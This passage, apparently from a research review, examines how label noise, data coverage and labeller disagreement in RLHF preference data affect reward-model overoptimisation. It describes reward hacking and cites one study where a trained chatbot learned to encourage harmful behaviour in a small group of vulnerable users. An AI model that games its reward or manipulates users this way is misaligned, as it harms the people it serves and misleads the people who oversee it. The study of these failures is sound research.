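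- Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the best N. A developer has no gold score and may stop too early or too late, so the peaks are the most that each dataset could deliver.
- They trained no policy. Besides best-of-N they tried giving each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods can only choose among responses that the starting policy has already written, whereas a policy in training can move towards responses that would almost never appear in such a sample.

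In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, whereas the theory assumes they are Gaussian. The formula therefore tolerates some departure from its assumptions, at least in this direction.

Reward-model accuracy also depends only weakly on dataset size, and it varies with what the dataset contains. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on increasingly large portions of four public datasets. Accuracy rose most with SafeRLHF, by 2.4 to 4.7% on its own test set for each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, a set of outside comparisons about chat, reasoning and safety, extra labels often did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements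 on helpfulness and harmlessness. These experiments measured only accuracy, but like the gold-model experiments, they suggest that a developer gains little by adding more of the same data.

### Training on wrong labels

The simplest way to study label noise is to swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model with 30% of the labels swapped and another with the labels unaltered. They trained a policy against each with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and used a third, open reward model to give the responses a "gold" score. The gold score rose throughout training with unaltered labels, but with 30% swapped it fell in the later part and the policy moved further from its starting point.

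The policy from the unaltered labels had a win rate of 74.3%, and the policy from the labels with random errors had a win rate of 48.7%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two policies cannot have been compared with each other. They were probably compared with a set of reference answers, with GPT-4 as judge, as in the rest of the paper. If so, the random label errors removed most of the benefit of RLHF and also caused overoptimisation. This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that cleaner labels reduce reward hacking, but it comes from one comparison at one noise rate.

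Dai and colleagues flipped fewer labels, 15% of those used to train a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy reward model. This lowered the gold score under every training method they compared, though they show the drop only as curves. Their own method, which steers the policy away from words that are improbable under the preference data, still scored highest and avoided overoptimisation.

Dai and colleagues also tried ensembles, the remedy used in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which they list among the earlier studies with noisy labels. This method involves training several reward models, then either using the lowest score as the reward or subtracting a penalty when the scores differ. Their four reward models differed only in their random seeds. Such models disagree where the data don't determine the score, but a wrong label pushes all four in the same direction, so the ensemble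 offers less protection against labelling errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a gentler form of noise, drawing each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The worse response wins 38% of the time when the two gold scores differ by 0.5, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The errors therefore fall mainly on pairs where a mistake matters little, whereas uniform flipping reverses a third of even the clearest comparisons. The square-root-log curve still fitted the peak gold scores, with an R-squared of about 0.95 to 0.96, although log M now fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy. The gain therefore still grows in the same slow way, but the noise may still have done harm, and Aouad and colleagues do not report how much it reduced the reward. They did not test the 4-billion-parameter proxy with noise.

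The number of wrong labels is thus a poor guide to the damage they do. A third of the labels changed in Aouad and colleagues' experiment and a slightly smaller share in Zhang and colleagues', but only the second experiment reversed many clear preferences.

### Accuracy, confidence and score differences

Shen and colleagues reached an apparently different conclusion. They flipped labels in four public datasets and found that reward models were largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, most of the models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy on the test set.

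Part of the conflict comes from how the loss of accuracy is measured. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a reward model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The worst case in Shen and colleagues' results, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, kept 79% of its accuracy. If it had started at 70%, it would have ended at about 55%.

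Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy after flipping, and their results vary widely by dataset. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary reward models in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
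| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

HH-RLHF looks robust on RewardBench partly because its score was low to begin with. Flipping the first 20% of labels in Skywork-Reward, whose makers selected its data carefully for quality, lowered the score by 14 points.

The rest of the conflict concerns the reward models' confidence, which accuracy does not measure. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Most predictions stayed on the right side of 50%, so accuracy changed little.

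As the earlier example of label noise showed, random flips shrink score differences but keep their order. Large differences shrink most. If 30% of labels flip at random, a true preference of probability p appears in the data with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. A mild preference of 60% becomes 54%, and the score difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16. A near-unanimous preference of 99% becomes 70%, and the difference shrinks from 4.6 to 0.83. The strong preference now counts about 5 times as much as the mild one, down from 11 times. This changes how a policy trades off a serious fault against a small improvement in style.

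Smaller score differences alone would not cause reward hacking. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and under a fixed KL penalty smaller differences make the policy move less, whereas Zhang and colleagues' noisy reward model made it move more. A more likely cause is that noise shrinks only the well-supported differences. With 30% of labels flipped, the fitted difference between two responses that labellers have compared many times cannot exceed 0.85, but a response they have seen once can still receive a large score from a single wrong label. Some mistaken differences therefore stay large and stand out more against the shrunken correct ones. They barely affect held-out accuracy because such responses are rare in the test data too.

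Neither experiment isolates this explanation. Shen and colleagues measured confidence in reward models, and Zhang and colleagues compared policies without separating the effect of lower confidence from that of wrong rankings. One could separate the two effects by stretching the noisy reward model's scores to match the spread of the clean model's, then training a new policy. If that policy's gold score still fell late in training, wrong rankings would be the cause.

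### Filtering, flipping and smoothing suspect labels

A common way to find bad labels to repair is to measure preference strength, which is the score a reward model gives the recorded winner minus the score it gives the recorded loser. A large positive value means the model's scores match the label. A value near zero means the model scores the two responses about equally, and a large negative value suggests the label is wrong. Averaging over several reward models makes the measure steadier.

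A developer can then discard the pairs with the lowest strength (filtering), swap their labels (flipping), or train the reward model to make less confident predictions about them (smoothing).

A result from Zhang and colleagues allows a comparison between discarding suspicious labels and flipping them. They corrupted 40% of the labels by flipping them, then sorted the pairs by training loss, which is the same as sorting by preference strength because the loss falls as the strength rises. With their method, 83% of the most suspicious 40% were wrong. Of every 100 labels, 40 are wrong, and discarding the 40 most suspicious removes 33 wrong labels and 7 correct ones. That leaves 60 labels with 7 errors, a noise rate of about 11%. Flipping the same 40 would keep all 100 labels but leave 14 errors, 7 that were missed and 7 that the flipping introduced.

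Smoothing replaces the training target of 100% with a lower one, such as 90%. Training then no longer pushes the score difference between two responses above 2.2, the value at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 90%. This keeps the score of a response that won its only comparison by luck from growing too large, although the response still ranks above its rival. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, smoothing all labels equally raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 69.9% with 20% of labels flipped, but lowered it slightly with 40% flipped.

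Tests of trained policies give some evidence that filtering helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the half of HH-RLHF with the lowest loss, without adding any noise. The resulting policy won 41% and lost 22% of its comparisons on helpfulness, against 32% and 25% with the full dataset. On harmlessness, wins rose from 40% to 64%. These figures do not show whether the gold score would still have started to fall with longer training.

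A reward model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its current mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models side by side. In each batch, one selects the 70 to 80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other learns from them. Every pass through the data starts with the clearest pairs.

| Method (RewardBench accuracy, %) | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
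|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One reward model filtering its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Clearest pairs first, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two reward models filtering for each other, no ordering | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Two reward models filtering for each other, clearest pairs first | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Either the ordering or the mutual filtering alone gives most of the improvement, and combining them adds another 2 to 4 points. The full method gains 10 points over ordinary training at 40% noise and 11 points with no added noise, so the gain does not measure the harm done by the flipped labels.

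Every method based on preference strength shares a weakness, because it uses the reward model's scores as evidence of whether a label is correct. If labellers consistently favour flattery, a comparison won by a flattering response has a high preference strength and stays in the data. A correct label on a rare flaw that the reward model has not yet learned to detect has a low strength, so the filter removes it, even though such labels are the most useful against reward hacking. The remaining errors are also no longer random, because they are the ones that agree with the reward model's scores. Filtering can therefore replace noise, which would average out with more labels, with a small bias that more labels would not remove.

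### How noisy public datasets are

The right amount of filtering depends on how many labels are wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues got 76 to 77% accuracy when they discarded 10 to 30% of each batch, but 72% when they discarded 40%.

They also cite 2024 estimates of label noise in public datasets. Those from Yang Gao, Alon and Metzler are 15 to 37% for MT-Bench, 21 to 27% for the TL;DR summaries, 22 to 36% for Chatbot Arena, 36 to 42% for Stanford Human Preferences and 35% for WebGPT. Binghai Wang and colleagues put HH-RLHF at 20 to 30%. If these estimates are right, the noise rates in the experiments above are realistic, and a reward model trained on "unaltered" public labels has already learned from noisy data.

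Estimating a dataset's noise rate requires a second opinion on its labels, and the estimate depends on how one interprets the disagreements. Shen and colleagues quote an agreement rate of 73% between labellers for the InstructGPT data. Counting every disagreement as an error gives a noise rate of 27%. If instead each pair of responses has a correct label and two labellers err independently, an error rate of 16% each is enough to explain the disagreement, because either of them may be the one who erred. If some labellers disagree because their preferences differ, the error rate is lower still.

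Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. This gives a usable number, but it measures how often the new labellers disagree with the old ones. It therefore includes unusual but sincere preferences as errors, and excludes mistakes that both sets of labellers make.

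## Experiments on coverage: rare prompts, unusual responses and fresh labels

Preference data can have three kinds of gap in coverage. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot for cooking questions. The preference data lack *prompt coverage* if they include thousands of questions about recipes but none about allergies. They lack *response coverage* if labellers compared only short, plain answers, while the trained policy writes long ones with invented references. They lack *high-end coverage* if labellers often compared a good answer with a bad one but rarely compared two very good ones. The reward model then has little basis for choosing between the answers that a well-trained policy gives.

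### Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes

Iterated RLHF improves response coverage by having labellers compare responses from the new policy after each round of training. The developer then retrains the reward model before training the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds with a gold reward model in place of the labellers.

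Their policy had 410 million parameters, the main proxy reward models 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection made for simulating RLHF. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues tracked proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the others with eight.

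The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. The policies therefore moved far beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-N sampling.

In the first round, the average gold score turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round of policy training restarted from the original fine-tuned policy.

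Wolf and colleagues compared training the proxy on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, and on all comparisons pooled, which came to 4,000 by the fourth round. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

These results roughly separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity. In round four, a proxy trained on only the latest data has as many labels as the round-one proxy, and the policies trained against the two proxies start from the same place. The main difference is which policy wrote the compared responses. The later proxy avoided the collapse, which is good evidence that response coverage matters in itself. Pooling and sampling both use responses from all four rounds, but pooling provides four times as many comparisons, so its further advantage probably comes from quantity.

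The benefit may be smaller for a developer who starts with more data. The first round used 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that proxies needed to beat guessing in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used different models and prompts, so that threshold may not apply here, but the first proxy was probably weak because it had too few labels as well as too little coverage.

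The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method. More remained than the average scores show. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then compared their full distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high divergence, and they did so fastest in the first round.

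It is unclear whether further rounds would remove the rest. In the sense borrowed from the theory of performative prediction, a reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produced gives the same reward model again. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a small change in scores can make a quite different response the best one.

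Fresh labels helped less when the policy had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, its average gold score did not exceed zero in rounds three and four. With the same rule for sampling labels, policies restarted from the original improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become less varied. Such a policy explores few alternatives, and it probably also produces response pairs too similar for their labels to improve the reward model much.

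A compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final parameters. Performance then improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. A developer who plans several rounds should therefore keep the original policy and restart from it, even though this gives up the progress from earlier policy training.

When the proxies had 70 million parameters, combining the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling the data from those rounds. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the minimum of the reward models' scores had, by the fourth round, come close to matching pooled data.

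### Why repeated instructions are a weak test of prompt coverage

Wolf and colleagues also tested the effect of prompt coverage. When they sampled 1,000 comparisons from all rounds, some instructions appeared several times and others not at all. They compared this sample with one in which every instruction appeared exactly once. Full coverage had a slight advantage between 100 and 250 nats and made little difference elsewhere, so they conclude that prompt coverage has limited impact.

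The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this broad. If each of four rounds supplies a random quarter of the sample, about 680 of the 1,000 instructions appear at least once (1,000 × (1 − 0.75⁴)). The missing 320 are a random selection, so the sample keeps roughly the same mix of topics and tasks. A type of prompt that makes up 1% of the instructions would have ten examples with full coverage and about seven without it. A type absent from the 1,000 instructions is missing in both cases.

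The evaluation also could not have detected much reward hacking on rare prompts, because the test instructions come from the same collection and the gold score is an average over all of them. If a policy lost two points of gold score on a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the test set, the average would fall by only 0.02. The result shows that a developer need not worry much about repeated instructions, but it leaves open whether adding allergy questions to a dataset of recipe questions would prevent reward hacking on allergies.

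The experiment by Aouad and colleagues does not settle this either, because the number of labels and the variety of prompts rose together. Wolf and colleagues' algorithm uses the same instructions in every round, so pooling data across rounds added labels and new kinds of response but no new prompts. Pooling still helped, which shows that more data can help when prompt coverage stays fixed, but not how much more a wider range of prompts would have helped.

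### Telling very good responses apart

As a policy improves, more of the reward model's comparisons are between good responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among high-scoring responses cause most overoptimisation.

They measure the true quality of a response by its rank among the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A policy's average quality is then the same as its win rate against the starting policy. They assume that the proxy score u is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that the proxy may put responses in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of responses with proxy score u, the best policy under a KL coefficient β has

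win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

When β = 0.1, the exponential weighting causes 63% of the trained policy's responses to come from the tenth with the highest proxy scores. The divergence depends only on β, because it is determined by the proxy scores whether or not they are right.

The formula gives these win rates for two faulty reward models, one that reverses the order of the worst 40% of responses and one that reverses the order of the best 40%.

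| β | Divergence (nats) | Correct order | Worst 40% reversed | Best 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 65% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 98% | 62% |

Errors among the worst responses soon stop mattering, while errors among the best make the win rate rise and then fall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also calculate that a reward model can come close to the ideal at moderate divergence even if it ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly.

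The weight in the formula depends on the proxy score, so the errors that matter are those among responses the reward model scores highly, whatever their true quality. In the table's last column these responses are all fairly good, which is why the win rate never falls below 60%. A bad response at the top of the proxy's ranking, such as the tornado that one proxy ranked above a sponge in Gao and colleagues' riddle, does far more damage, and comparisons between two excellent answers may not correct that error. A developer therefore needs labels on both the excellent responses and the bad ones that the reward model scores highly.

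Excellent responses are hard to obtain because the starting policy rarely writes them. A developer can take them from a stronger model, but that may reduce response coverage, because the stronger model writes differently from the policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off with 5,000 medical prompts. GPT-4.1 labelled one set of response pairs from the starting policy and another from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set and a third on both, then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, against each reward model. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as judge. It also gives each policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded with expert-curated rubrics.

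| Source of the compared responses | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Excellent responses alone gave the worst results. Adding them to the policy's own responses doubled the comparisons and raised the win rate, but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that a language-model judge favours. GPT-4.1 supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so learning its biases would look like an improvement. They also note that other developers have trained good reward models on other models' responses, but with up to 20 million samples. The table reports only one result per dataset, so it cannot show whether overoptimisation began earlier or later.

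Their own solution replaces the preference reward model with rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes a list of criteria for each prompt, compares two strong responses, and adds criteria that distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and received equal scores. The revised rubric included a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did.

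When the rubrics were revised once or not at all, the policy's win rate peaked early in a long training run and then fell rapidly. Revising them repeatedly, using responses from 16 models, delayed the decline until late in training on both medical and financial prompts. This is direct evidence that attention to very good responses can postpone reward hacking, but the experiment used rubric rewards, and the result may not transfer to a reward model trained on preferences.

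Accuracy explains the results less well. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40% of pairs of strong responses before revision and 49% after four revisions with excellent responses, counting ties as errors. Using a more diverse set of excellent responses lowered agreement slightly, to 48%, but raised the win rate on medical prompts from 31% to 34%, so something other than accuracy on strong pairs must have contributed.

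Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend nearly the opposite approach. They train an initial reward model, use it to score both responses in each pair, and discard pairs whose scores are close. They report that reward models trained on the remaining data are better calibrated and produce policies that GPT-4 judges to be better. The "diversity" they argue against is variety in the size of the score differences, and they did not vary the range of prompts. But their filter would discard many comparisons between two very good responses.

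Lin and colleagues base their case on the reliability of the labels. When two responses have similar scores, a single label records a nearly even preference as a definite one. They asked GPT-4 to judge each of 512 pairs 12 times. It gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest score differences, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest. Repeated labelling could settle the close pairs, but they calculate that estimating a preference near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels per pair.

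Their mathematical argument is weaker. It compares the training loss from one label with the loss averaged over many labels, and concludes that larger score differences bring the two closer. But the derivation multiplies two averages as if they were independent, when both depend on the score difference Δ. For one pair, under their own assumptions, the gap is Δ/(1 + e^Δ). The gap is zero when the scores are equal and largest at a difference of about 1.3, so it gives no reason to discard the pairs with the closest scores.

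The value of close comparisons probably depends on how well the labeller can see the difference. A doctor who notices that one of two otherwise excellent answers omits urgent imaging gives a useful label, while a hurried labeller who chooses on instinct mostly adds noise. Discarding close pairs may improve the average label but still leave the reward model unable to make the distinctions that matter late in training. Lin and colleagues assess their filter using win rates, which would not show when overoptimisation sets in.

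### Changing the mix of prompts

Developers choose prompts for the preference data and again for training the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompts used to train the policy. These ByteDance researchers, a different group from the Shen and colleagues who flipped labels in public datasets, worked with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Adding 5 million prompts to the original 1 million did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

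Shen, Liu and colleagues used a reward model that compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equal quality. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, it was the response that a conventional preference reward model chose as the best of several from the starting policy. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, apparently beating the reference. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and used patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

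They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between domains, and added these to the original million. The policy continued to improve between steps 2,000 and 4,000, where training on the original prompts alone had levelled off. With the larger model, the selection raised the overall score on a harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

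More varied prompts can therefore make reward hacking worse if the reward model cannot accurately score the responses to them. *Rufus-Air* reported a similar problem with the varied prompts of HelpSteer 3. The selection method limits the policy's training prompts to those on which the reward model is reliable. Wider preference data would instead be meant to make the reward model reliable on more prompts, but Shen, Liu and colleagues did not test this.

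Their evidence that the selected prompts are harder to exploit is also indirect. A low score may just mean that a prompt is difficult and the policy still has a lot to learn from it. They describe the selected prompts as both more difficult and less prone to reward hacking, but the experiment does not separate the two. They identified reward hacking by inspection and do not report how often it occurred before and after selection.

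In the same study, test scores differed more clearly by type of reward. On tasks checked by a program, scores rose throughout training. Where the reward model compared responses with a correct answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. Where no correct answer was available, they rose until about step 2,100 and then declined. The mix of training tasks therefore affects how soon reward hacking appears, even if the preference data stays the same. Shen, Liu and colleagues applied this finding by training on coding and mathematics first.

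The prompts used to test reward models can also be too narrow. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark around requests that call for a particular style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four versions of the request, each with a different response as the best answer. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

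Because the same four responses appear with every version, a reward model that ignored the request would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 70% on pairs and 49% on picking the best response. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses identically across three phrasings of the same request only 58% of the time.

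A policy trained against such a reward model might learn to write in one favoured style whatever the user asked for. Zhou and Li did not train policies, so this is a conjecture. They also did not vary the reward models' training data, so the low scores could come from poor prompt coverage in the preference data, from labellers who favoured one style, or from the way the reward models were built. Language models wrote all the requests and responses, so the difficulty may differ for requests from real users.

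### Rare users and rare prompts

A policy can learn to exploit a weakness that only a few users have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a policy on individual ratings without a reward model or pairs of responses. They trained over several rounds, each time collecting ratings on the latest policy's conversations.

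In one setting, users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while others approved when it gave sound advice. The background given to the chatbot hinted at the type of user by describing some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it behaved appropriately with everyone else.

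Such a fault is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random check of 50 conversations would include none of them 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Williams and colleagues also found that the trained policies often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that a language-model judge flagged as harmful worked better, but sometimes led the policy to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

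The vulnerable users in this experiment were present in the data and rated the policy's actual responses, but their ratings rewarded harm, so poor coverage did not cause the problem. More ratings from the same users would have reinforced the harmful behaviour. Wider coverage of rare cases helps only if someone judges those cases well, which in this setting might mean asking a clinician instead of the user. The experiment also had no preference reward model, which might have failed to learn such a small group's preferences or applied them to everyone.

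None of these studies measures how reward hacking changes when only the share of rare prompts in the preference data varies. The gold-model design would make such an experiment fairly easy to run. One could hold the number of comparisons and the source of the responses constant, replace 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 ordinary prompts with prompts of one rare type, and train a policy against each resulting reward model. One would need to plot the gold score on the rare prompts separately, because an average over all prompts would hide a collapse on the rare ones.

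## Studies of human labellers: disagreement, inconsistency and shared error

Researchers who use a gold model or flip labels at random decide in advance what the labelling errors will look like, but when they use human labellers they have to find out. Labellers may disagree because somebody was careless or because they want different things. Even when they all agree, they may have missed the same mistake.

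### Why labellers disagree

Public preference datasets usually give one combined label per comparison, which hides any disagreement among labellers. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *Chasing the Tail*) obtained the individual judgements for two such datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5.

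The researchers counted a pair of responses as divided if labellers disagreed about which was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. Labellers were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one labeller who significantly preferred it. The usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

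The researchers derived ten sources of disagreement, grouped into four classes, from 100 pairs in each dataset that had divided labellers. A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
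| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not labelling mistakes. Their method supports a slightly weaker claim, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking labellers why they had chosen one or whether they would choose the same way again. Two answers can differ in length even when the labeller picked one almost at random. The researchers' own classifications also agreed only moderately,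 with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

Disagreements about errors are less common but matter more for reward hacking. Suppose a response contains an invented reference, each labeller has a 30% chance of noticing it, and those who miss it prefer the response because it looks well sourced. A single labeller then gives the right label 30% of the time. A majority vote of five gives it only 16% of the time, although at least one of the five notices the invented reference in 83% of cases. In this example, majority voting makes the label less accurate and discards the judgements that would be most useful for training the reward model.

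### How reward models score divided pairs

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct give two responses similar scores when labellers are divided over which is better. One was trained to predict helpfulness scores from the combined HelpSteer2 labels. The gap between its scores for the two responses averaged 1.57 points where labellers agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they were strongly divided and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. The model therefore scored strongly divided pairs much more like clear wins than like ties.

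Training the reward model on every individual label, instead of the majority's choice, did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered the average predicted probability for the favoured response from 79% to 67% on pairs with a clear winner, but also from 66% to 58% on pairs that labellers agreed were ties. The model's predictions became less confident overall but did not distinguish the pairs on which people disagree.

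The researchers also checked whether a small score gap could identify divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large public ones. Such a reward model would push a policy about as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards an answer everyone prefers, though the researchers did not train a policy to test this.

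Language models acting as judges also fail to reflect human disagreement, which affects how researchers measure reward hacking. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs on which people were divided, compared with 73% of pairs on which they agreed. When people were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A policy's win rate may therefore rise partly because the policy has learned which responses the judge favours when people disagree.

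### Whether labellers agree with themselves

A settled difference in taste should survive a second asking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to six decades of research in which people answered survey questions on which they had no real opinion. They distinguish four types of response:

- A *non-attitude* comes from a labeller who has no preference but has to answer something.
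- A *constructed preference* is one that the labeller forms on the spot from whichever consideration comes to mind, so it may change with the context.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself, for instance when a labeller misunderstands the scale.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the labeller's actual values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

They propose discarding or down-weighting the first type, improving the questions that produce the second, and fixing the task that produces the third. Only the fourth is a sound basis for methods that represent several points of view.

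Developers can use four consistency tests to help tell the types apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing a labeller's answers to different items that involve the same value. The tests can't detect when labellers understand the question differently. For example, one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both can answer consistently.

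Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They calculate that repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues built to study individual and cultural differences in feedback. In 44 cases, one person's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One labeller scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

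The estimate of how often inconsistency occurs is also uncertain. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs from PRISM (20%), but only 65 of the 136 involved the same response both times. In the others, the labeller may have had a good reason to change the score.

The rewording test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Among these requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that they judged equivalent in meaning. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

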